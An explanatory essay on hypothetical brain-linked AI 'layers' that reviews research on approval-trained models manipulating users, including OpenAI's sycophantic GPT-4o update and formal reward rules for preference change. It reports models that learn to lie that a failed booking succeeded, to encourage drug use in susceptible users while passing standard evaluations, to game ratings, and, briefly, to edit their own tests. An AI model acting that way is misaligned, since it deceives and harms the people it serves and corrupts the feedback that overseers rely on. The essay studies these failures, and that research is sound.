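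### How far this is from control of the drives

Brain implants in 2026 read best from the parts of the cortex that plan movement. They let paralysed people move a cursor, and in a 2024 University of California, Davis study, an implant turned one man's attempts to speak into text with about 97 per cent accuracy. Nobody can read what someone wants nearly that accurately. The markers for depression and binge eating indicate a person's state only roughly, and researchers had to find them separately for each patient.

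Stimulating the brain is even less precise than reading its activity. A clinician can adjust the voltage, the frequency, the length of each pulse and the shape of the electric field. But the current affects a relatively large volume of tissue and changes activity far beyond it, and *Update on Neuromodulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* says researchers are far from understanding how. Olds's experiments on rats suggest why it would be hard to target one drive. He estimated that in the rear of the hypothalamus, the site linked to hunger lay so close to sites serving other drives that a slightly stronger current reached a different mixture of them. Human brains are much larger than rat brains, but the electrodes used in them are larger too.

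Today's devices therefore can't reduce loneliness without affecting anything else. They can make a person euphoric, calm, aroused, compulsive or fond of a particular singer, but usually no one predicted the effect. A layer would need far finer electrodes, or some other way of reaching particular cells, to reshape drives at will. It could wirehead its host without them, since the man in Tübingen reported perfect happiness when his ordinary implant was set to four volts.

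Most of the human evidence comes from people with severe illnesses, often in reports on a single patient, and their reward systems may have worked abnormally before stimulation. A healthy person might respond more weakly or more strongly. In each case a person also controlled the current, and it mattered who. The woman with chronic pain turned up her own current until stimulation took over her life, whereas Synofzik kept his patient at three volts because he was considering more than the patient's next rating. A layer that set the current itself would need a similar reason to refuse an increase, which a rating from 1 to 10 doesn't provide.

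## Do AI systems trained on people's approval change those people?

The patient in Tübingen rated his well-being from 1 to 10, and a doctor decided what to do with the number. Users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT can also rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and at least one company has used these ratings directly in training. Assistants act on people only through words, not electrodes. But they are the closest thing in use to a layer that its makers reward for pleasing its host, so they offer a first test of whether the influence incentive has effects outside a mathematical model.

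People who worry that AI systems trained on approval change their users often treat three claims as one: that this training makes a system manipulative, that the manipulation changes what users believe or want, and that the system acts in order to change them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a chatbot could flatter users without persuading them, or change them a great deal without aiming to.

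### Rewarding a model for a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on approval to see what it would learn. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The team trained the model to produce more of what these users liked and less of what they disliked, then repeated the process with fresh conversations. There were four scenarios:

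- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- Other users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Some users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
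- When users raised political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold, however extreme.

The training method could only select the better-rated replies from those the model produced, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

The undecided users are most like Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories. In the simulation, users who tried the harmful thing enjoyed it and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Changing the user could therefore raise the model's ratings. The team concedes that this setup is unrealistic.

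Many people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the team reran the therapy scenario with a user group in which only 2 per cent would. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The background notes hinted that these users were gullible or dependent, but the model also learned to target them without such hints. On standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery), it scored about the same as before training.

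Attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to screen out bad conversations often helped more, but in the booking scenario the trained model stopped lying and began steering users away from booking instead.

These results show that training on approval can make a model manipulative, but not how often it will, because the researchers chose scenarios where they expected harmful behaviour and simulated users who would reward it. The results also leave open whether rewarding results further ahead increases harmful behaviour, as the theory suggests. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly when the researchers rewarded results up to ten steps ahead, which they attributed to unstable training.

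### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar happened with real users in 2025. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

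OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The user trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

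The episode is evidence that training on users' approval can make a released product more sycophantic, though OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. Researchers need a controlled experiment to find out whether flattery changes what users believe or want.

### Flattery after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy was in 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The team also tested them on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

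The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person the forum had blamed for a quarrel, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, they recalled a real quarrel they had had and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much difference a sycophantic reply made, compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

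| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still present, when people discussed their own lives. Participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

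A weakness of the experiments is that they compared supportive replies with critical ones. In the live chat, one version of the chatbot had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other had to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to the team's 2025 preprint of the same title. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from criticism that made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

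*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared chatbot users with people who talked to no AI. Each of the 1,500 participants did ten tasks from a set of 30, which included dividing up investments, giving money away and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

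The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas entrenchment would have moved them further apart. People also became slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to push people apart.

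Flattery still had some effect, since the more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did. But even the more sycophantic chatbot left people no further apart than those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the replies generally outweighed the flattery.

The two teams also seem to disagree about whether users like flattery, but they made different comparisons. Participants in the quarrel experiments preferred supportive responses to critical ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed an extremely sycophantic chatbot less than a mildly sycophantic one and found it less useful. People may like flattery only up to a point, which would explain both results.

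The subject probably matters as well. Few people's self-respect depends on a stock-market forecast, but most would rather hear that they behaved well in a quarrel. The lonely man's decisions about his friends seem closer to the quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on people's political attitudes. Flattery can also do harm by leaving a mistake uncorrected. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices working on problem-solving tasks corrected more of their wrong beliefs when they used a less sycophantic chatbot.

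### Missing a chatbot more while liking it less

These experiments measured people soon after a conversation, but an AI layer might stay with a person for years. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

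To control how hard the chatbot tried to befriend people, the team added a pattern of activity, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. They could set its strength anywhere from −1 to +1. At the low end, the chatbot was cold and formal. At the high end, it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, which the researchers call relationship-seeking.

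In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But attachment grew, with people becoming sadder from week to week about conversations ending, and this sadness increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions. After the month, people who had used those versions were also about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used the cold ones. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind.

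The researchers interpret these results using Berridge and Robinson's distinction between wanting and liking, which they drew from brain studies. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. If the conversations were also about emotional topics instead of politics, they estimate one more person for every 11.

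The team measured sadness at parting, and "wanting" is a generous name for that. Much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and someone can have good reason to be sad about losing a thing they value. But the month of conversations did not seem to do them much good, since relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

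If the chatbots had reduced people's need for company, or met it, loneliness scores should have fallen. The chatbots did neither. They seem to have given people a new want and left their need for company unmet, so they would have received no reward under the scoring in the company example.

However, an engineer who scored the models on first impressions would have chosen the relationship-seeking ones. Kirk and colleagues set the level of relationship-seeking themselves, so their trial doesn't show that training on approval produces it. But companies often train models on people's reactions to a single conversation, which is when relationship-seeking is most attractive. Its appeal and the attachment it caused both peaked at moderate levels, around 0.5 on the trial's scale. The team placed the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking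 than older ones.

### Out-arguing champion debaters

Attachment grew over weeks, but a conversation can change someone's mind in minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

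The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Musk wants a faster link between people and machines, and speed appears to be part of why these systems are persuasive.

The experiments tested the ability to change people's minds, though, not what a system does when its makers reward it for approval. Changing someone's mind with information is not necessarily manipulation. A layer with an incentive to influence people could use this ability well or badly.

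### A week of real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm in ordinary use. The study, led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, covered 1.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: users coming to believe something false, leaving moral judgements to the AI, and handing over important personal decisions.

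Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

Evidence that harm had occurred was rarer still, appearing in 0.048 per cent of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. Some users had sent personal messages that Claude wrote and later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own. The team detected no users who had adopted value judgements that conflicted with their own values, which is the harm most like reshaping. But the method relied on signs such as regret, which a person whose values had changed might not feel.

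Riskier conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, which fits the quarrel experiments. They also became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the team could not determine. This does not prove that Claude changed anyone's beliefs. In the conversations with a risk of false beliefs, users most often sought confirmation and built on the answers, so many may already have held the belief. The grading is also uncertain. The AI's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

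### Did the system mean to do it?

Williams and colleagues looked for intent by letting one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. With susceptible users, the reasoning quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive, nearly always for the user's supposed benefit. In rare cases the model wrote down a harmful motive without claiming to help the user. Its reasoning changed when the team gave it the same user without the traits that marked him as susceptible.

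A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produces its answer, so this may not be evidence of a plan. The team had trained the model without any written reasoning, so it may have learned the harmful habit first and produced reasons to fit it later.

Targeting can also arise without a plan. If dependent users approve of encouragement and everyone else disapproves, training will teach the model to encourage users who show signs of dependence, whether or not it represents how its words affect people. The models that edited their own tests may also have acted without a plan.

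A more telling experiment would ensure that users changed by a model's flattery no longer rated it more highly. A model that flatters people to make them easier to please should stop once it learns this, while one that flatters out of habit would carry on. But the model would have to understand how the ratings had changed, and it might then also realise that researchers were testing it.

A chatbot's intent may matter less to its users than it seems. Kirk and colleagues made their chatbots friendlier by adjusting a number, and people grew attached to them whether or not the chatbots aimed for that. Intent matters more to engineers, because a search for hostile plans would miss a harmful habit.

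### From a chat window to a brain

If a layer's makers rewarded it for its host's approval, it would have the same incentive to manipulate him, and the incentive could be stronger. The model in the therapy scenario had to pick out the 2 per cent of users who would reward manipulation. A layer trained on one host would get all its feedback from him, so if he was susceptible, all of its training would push it towards manipulation. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the problem to get worse in models trained for individual users.

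A constantly present layer would involve far more contact than these studies did. Participants in the four-week trial spent at most about three and a half hours with their chatbot, which a layer could exceed on its first morning. Their interest in AI companionship grew only with repeated use, so more contact might increase it further. But the effect may not grow in proportion to the hours, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and found the most intense one less appealing than a moderate one.

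More contact would also give the layer more information about its host, though it is unclear how much this would help it influence him. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. One team found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, chatbots with memory of earlier conversations mostly had no more effect than those without it. All of these systems had only text and survey answers to work from, whereas a layer that read brain activity might also detect when its host was tired or wavering.

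Brain signals could change the score because a signal of pleasure may arrive before any thought, while a person can think before giving a thumbs-up. In the same trial, relationship-seeking chatbots lifted people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but a month of these conversations did not improve their emotional health. If its makers scored a layer on immediate mood, every one of those conversations would count as a success. Continuous measurement could also help. People warmed to the colder chatbots over the month, and scoring a layer over months could capture that change, which a rating of the first session would miss.

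Knowing about the flattery might partly protect a host. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who weighed evidence perfectly. Knowing that the chatbot might be sycophantic made them much less likely to spiral into confident false beliefs, but some who knew still did. The simulated users could also tell which messages came from the chatbot, whereas a host who experienced the layer's suggestions as his own thoughts might not know which thoughts to discount.

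Unlike a layer with write access to a person's drives, the AI systems in these studies influenced people through words that they could argue with or stop reading. People changed their beliefs, intentions or attachment to a product, but none of the studies showed a weaker hunger or need for company. The patients with electrodes are a better guide to how far a layer could alter a drive directly, although their devices did not learn from approval.

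## Is a layer that serves present or stated wants safer?

The safety of an AI layer that aims only at what its host wants now, or says he wants, depends on which evidence sets its score and how much the layer can influence that evidence, however modest the aim sounds. Its makers could look for better evidence than a thumbs-up. They could read the drive signal in the host's brain, watch what he chooses, or go by what he says he wants. They could also use a record of his wishes from before he had the layer, or ask him later how things went.

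### Five kinds of evidence

The drive signal offers the least protection, because a layer with write access can quiet it directly.

Choices depend on skill and timing as well as wants, so they are less reliable than they look. Carroll and colleagues point out that a program that infers goals from behaviour may conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose. In research that Kanwal and Tran review, people often plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. A layer scored on the lonely man's choices could propose dinner with strangers at nine in the evening, when he is tired, and count his refusal as a preference for staying at home.

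People can explain what they want in words, but they do it badly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. In the paper's experiment, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar lotteries. The AI correctly predicted 71 per cent of their later choices from the instructions and 74 per cent from the earlier choices. With only two of those earlier choices, it predicted as well as it did from the instructions. Instructions written by an AI predicted about as well as the choice data, so the participants seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words.

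The gap is small, and lotteries are much simpler than friendships. A more worrying result for a host is that the participants were not significantly better than chance at picking which of the two AIs would serve them better.

A layer can also influence what its host says by choosing which question to ask. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. "Are you comfortable this evening?" and "Do you wish someone were here?" could likewise get different answers from the same man in the same situation.

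A record from before the layer avoids this, because persuasion can't alter it. The layer could still follow its wording without giving the man what he meant. If he had written that he wanted someone to talk to in the evenings, the layer might talk to him itself when he had meant human company.

A person who judges later has seen the results, but the layer has also had all that time to influence him.

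### The company example, rescored

Carroll and colleagues turn some of these options into scoring rules. Real-time reward judges each step by the person's cognitive state, θ, at that step. Three other rules use θ differently:

- *Initial reward* judges every step by the person as he was at the start, so the total is Σ Rθ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).
- *Final reward* judges every step, including the early ones, by the person as he is at the end. The total is Σ Rθₕ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where θₕ is his cognitive state after the last step.
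- *Myopic reward* uses his present θ but looks only one step ahead. At each step the system picks the action with the highest Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) and ignores everything after it.

In the company example, the layer earned 10 points for each day the man was contented. It lost 5 points a day if it met his need. If it damped the need instead, it lost 30 points once, plus 1 point a day for phoning him. Suppose the man with his original need would give 0 points to a day with only a phone call. The table shows the totals over 30 days, including those for a layer that leaves him lonely for 29 days and damps his need on the last one.

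| Scoring rule | Meeting the need | Damping on day 1 | Damping on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 150 | 240 | −50 |
| Initial reward | 150 | −60 | −60 |
| Final reward | 150 | 240 | 240 |

A layer with myopic reward maximizes each day's points instead of a 30-day total. On the first day, meeting his need for company earns 5 points and damping it earns −21, so the layer finds him company. The comparison is the same every day, so the layer never damps the need.

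Initial and myopic reward therefore both protect the man's need for company, at least with these numbers. Final reward doesn't protect it, and his 29 lonely days don't lower that reward, because once the layer has damped his need, he looks back on them and sees nothing wrong.

### Freezing the first preferences

Scoring the layer by the host's initial reward function removes its direct incentive to change him, because his later opinions don't affect the score. But the layer can then also keep him from changing for good reasons.

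Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers record his preferences. Under initial reward, the best policy is to keep exposing him to conspiracy theories. If he somehow returned to his old views, the best policy would be to convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, by which they mean that an AI system unnaturally keeps one person in the same frame of mind. They adapted the term from the worry that advanced AI might fix the values of a whole society. Recording Bob's preferences again every month might not end the lock-in, since he would ask for more of the same if he were still a conspiracy theorist.

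Lock-in can start with something small. In the cooking game, where players come to like whichever job they do, a player who cares only about delivering plates might pick up an onion because it is on the way. He would begin to enjoy carrying onions and score lower by his original standard, so a robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to stop him from picking it up. An AI layer might similarly steer its host away from a book, a friend or a job that could change what he wants.

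*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of weights. A system that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to the user's past selves and none to his future ones, and it may keep him from experiences that would have helped him grow. The paper proposes that the AI update its picture of the user quickly. This would tie him less to his past preferences, but the faster the updates, the closer the rule comes to real-time reward.

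An engineer might try to update the record only after the right kind of change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" changes in a person's moral judgements, which an AI should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. A later answer deserves more weight if the person has thought about all the information than if he has skipped some of it. The paper concludes that engineers need to understand what caused a change before deciding how to respond. An AI layer may be one of the causes of a change in its host.

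### The reluctant poet

Optimizing for a person's initial reward can also change the person, though the change itself earns no reward. Carroll and colleagues adapted an example from Parfit about a man they call Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he finds he hates it.

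Derek originally rates a life of poetry very highly, so a system that maximises initial reward will push him into it and keep him there, even though the poet he becomes rates each step at −10. The system changes his preferences completely as a side effect of serving his original ones. Maximising real-time reward, which worked so badly for Bob, would have left Derek alone.

In Derek's case the change comes after the success, but a change can also be the means to success. The same paper describes a man who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. His original wish is now satisfied, and the score by that standard rises from −1 to 0. But he now worries about water and still misses his target, and he rates his situation at −5.

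An AI layer might do something similar with a drive. If a host said he wanted to eat or exercise more, the layer might meet that target by making him hungrier or more afraid of illness. A frozen standard stops the layer from lowering the target, but not from changing his drives to meet it.

### Asking him afterwards

People usually understand an experience better once it is over, which is the main attraction of final reward. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training AI with hindsight, explains that people who rate an AI's advice straight away are rating what they expect to happen, and the AI may have shaped that expectation. It proposes showing them a simulation of what happens next before they give feedback, and argues on theoretical grounds that this generally reduces misalignment. The chatbot that falsely claimed to have made a booking would do badly under this rule, because the customer would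 find out there was no booking.

Hindsight works there because the customer still wants the trip. It can correct a false belief about the outcome, but not a change in the standard he judges it by. The man whose need for company has faded could watch an accurate recording of his whole month and still approve of it.

Carroll and colleagues say that final reward gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people, because their earlier selves have no say. Under real-time reward, converting Bob is the better choice for the system only from the third step, but under final reward it is better after one step. This is because the converted Bob gives his own conversion 100 points, while the original Bob would have given only 10 for being left alone.

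The layer also only needs to influence the person at the moment of judgement. Suppose it could lift the lonely man's mood on the last evening, for a penalty of 30 points, so that he looked back fondly and gave all 30 days a 10. It would earn 270 points without arranging any phone calls. In Derek's case, the best policy under final reward is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him. This apparently works because he then becomes the ambitious Derek again, who is delighted to have been a poet.

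An engineer might respond by delaying the verdict for a year. The delay would expose an artificial good mood that wore off, but not a lasting change.

### Looking only one step ahead

Myopic reward takes the opposite approach by rewarding the layer only for the next step, which rules out some kinds of influence. If building a habit takes 20 steps, the layer has no incentive to start.

A myopic system, which considers only immediate reward, can still influence users in ways that raise that reward, such as by showing clickbait. Carroll and colleagues model a user who responds better to a misleading headline than to ordinary news while she trusts the recommender, but responds less once the headline has disillusioned her. A myopic system shows her the headline right away. A system that maximizes real-time reward over two steps would show news first and clickbait second, when no later reward depends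 on her trust.

Initial reward also does badly here, because judging by a user's initial preferences can preserve her initial gullibility. She would have clicked when she trusted the recommender, so initial reward scores every further headline as though she still trusted it.

The company example came out well under myopic reward only because damping the need would have lost the layer 30 points on the first day. If it had lost fewer than 4, a myopic layer would have damped the need that evening. It would also favour a temporary fix. If numbing his loneliness until morning used 2 points, the layer would net 8, compared with 5 for meeting the need, so it would numb him every evening. His need for company would remain, but he would never act on it. The same layer would not give up 20 points to introduce him to a climbing club, even if the friends he made there left him easy to please for years.

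There isn't always a safe length of time in between, either. Carroll and colleagues built an artificial case in which influence is the best policy for every odd number of steps but no even number.

The next table shows what a system would do under each rule in four of the paper's examples.

| Rule | Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories | Derek, who longs to be a poet | A user who might get clickbait | Diana, too tired to exercise |
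|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Serves clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Final reward | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step | Serves news | Nudges her |
| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Serves clickbait while she trusts it | Leaves her alone |

Final reward does worst with Bob and best with the clickbait, in both cases because the later self decides. An engineer who knew in advance whether the later self would be wiser could pick the right rule for each case. But the engineer can't tell this from the scores alone, since Bob's and Diana's are identical.

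### The fox and the grapes

Even if the host seemed content throughout, engineers would still have reason to worry about which self to ask, because people are good at becoming content with what they have. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in his 1983 book, reissued as *Sour Grapes* (2016), to explain what he called *adaptive preferences*, which people form by fitting their aspirations to what is possible for them.

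Elster was arguing with utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster also objects that if wants adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use their satisfaction to decide what to do. Human wants don't adapt that far, but an AI layer with write access could bring them much closer to that point.

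LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thought the fox adjusts his desires unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. So the fox would be sincere if he told an interviewer that he had no interest in grapes.

A layer could benefit from this without directly altering the man's brain. If it made little effort to find him friends, he might decide after a year that he had never been very sociable. He would then report being as content as a man with many friends. The engineers would need to know what choices he had had before they could interpret his answer.

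People also get used to good and bad changes in their circumstances, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Critics of satisfaction measures often cite it, but *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* notes that researchers still debate how robust the evidence is and argues that the term covers several different processes.

Adaptation isn't always a mistake, either. A man of 50 who no longer wants to play professional football has adjusted his wants to his options, and he is better off for it. If the layer treated every adapted preference as false, it would keep reviving ambitions he had sensibly given up. His contentment is still weak evidence that things are going well for him, but it gets weaker as the layer gains control over his options.

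### When to take the host at his word

The best reason to follow the host's stated wants is his authority over his own life, more than the accuracy of what he says. A layer that sets aside what he says must act on some other theory of what is good for him, which he may not be able to see or dispute. He can compare his own instruction with what the layer did and complain, and his friends or a court could make the same comparison. Hardly anyone could check the layer's actions against a pattern of activity in his hypothalamus.

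A person can also state a wish that the other evidence leaves out. The man can say, "Find me friends, and leave my need for them alone." The layer can't infer the second half of that request from his hunger for company, and can't infer it clearly from his choice between a dinner and the sofa. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework only indirectly captures people's wishes about being influenced. If the layer obeyed such an instruction, it would not damp his need, however well damping scored.

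This defence holds well for ordinary errands. If the host asks for dinner, he knows what he means, can see whether it has arrived, and can ask for something else tomorrow. The layer has had little chance to create the wish and would gain little from doing so. The defence also holds for larger requests if he forms them away from the layer, has real alternatives and can take them back. It is weakest where the layer has spent years helping him decide what to ask for, because his instructions may then reflect the layer's own influence.

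A layer that follows his words also needs a way to choose between them and the rest of the evidence. Ellis and Huang found that when written instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was more likely than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. Neither approach is obviously wrong, but a host might not expect his layer's choice to depend on which company trained it.

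His words can also conflict with each other. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Both requests are clear, but the wording of the second doesn't show why she changed her mind. She may have decided that she had been too strict. Or the assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, may have soothed her worries about her health because it had learned that this pleased her more than nagging her to eat well.

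## Is a layer that serves the host's idealised wants safer?

Alice's assistant had two clear requests and no way to tell which one she would stand by. Engineers might instead have a layer work out and serve what its host would want if he knew more and had thought longer. Philosophers proposed this standard long before anyone thought of building it into a machine, and found many of its problems.

### From a thirsty traveller to a superintelligence

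Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and can drink either milk or water. He is dehydrated, so water would help and milk would make him feel worse, whatever he wants or believes. *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016), a blog post on the argument, points out that Lonnie could learn this from experience. Railton identified a person's good with what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and reasoned without mistakes.

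The better-informed Lonnie advises the actual Lonnie rather than replacing him. Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 explain why in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If you want to see a film, you should look up the times. A fully informed version of you already knows them, so has no wish to look them up, but would still advise you to do it.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turned a similar idea into a goal for a superintelligent AI. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, had matured together for longer and were closer to their own ideals. The AI would act on these wishes where they agree.

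Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a starting procedure that people could use to choose a better one. He declared his essay on it obsolete two days after writing it. He also thought CEV should cover everyone, because rules for combining separate individuals' wishes would be hard to correct later. An AI layer has only one host, so its makers would need what crazy88 and Muehlhauser call personal CEV.

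### What idealisation puts right

In the terms that Carroll and colleagues use, this is a *privileged reward*. The engineers choose one cognitive state, θ*, as the correct judge and score every step by it:

U = Σ Rθ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Suppose θ* is the lonely man after long and careful thought. He would presumably say that a feeling of friendship on the sofa is worthless without any friends, and that a day with only a phone call deserves 0 points. Finding him company then scores higher than damping his need for it, as it did under initial reward, because this more reflective man now awards the points instead of the man on the sofa.

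But optimising for initial reward also risked keeping a man like Bob a conspiracy theorist forever. An idealised Bob would know that the theories were false, so a layer that served his idealised wants would have no reason to keep showing the theories to the actual Bob. Serving idealised wants also helps in the clickbait case, since a well-informed user knows that the headline is misleading.

All this depends on what the idealised man would say. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, considers machines that produce bliss. Suppose people who spend time in them often come to regard that time as the highest good, because the brain receives such a strong reward. If becoming fully informed includes a session in the machine, the idealised man may ask for the electrodes. If it doesn't, somebody has decided that he is better off without that experience. That decision may well be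 right, but the engineers would be basing it on their own view of wireheading.

### Overruling him for his own good

Even if idealisation prevents wireheading, it gives the layer a reason for *paternalism*, which means overriding the host's wishes for his own good. Wireheading would make a man with no friends feel that he has company, whereas a paternalistic layer might give him a dozen friends and a full diary even though he hates every evening he spends with them.

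He would also complain, which the wireheaded man would not. A layer that served his stated wants would have to treat the complaint as evidence of a mistake and correct it, but one that served his idealised wants could conclude that he had not thought about the matter long enough.

Yudkowsky saw this danger and measured the *distance* of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B. He might need years of education to accept other conclusions, and he could never understand some of them. Yudkowsky thought that people who help others should go only as far as those others would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer.

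But Yudkowsky thought an AI called for different precautions, and one of his examples shows why. Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve, and that he believes hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as something Fred really wants, and hardly anyone would want a layer to help with it.

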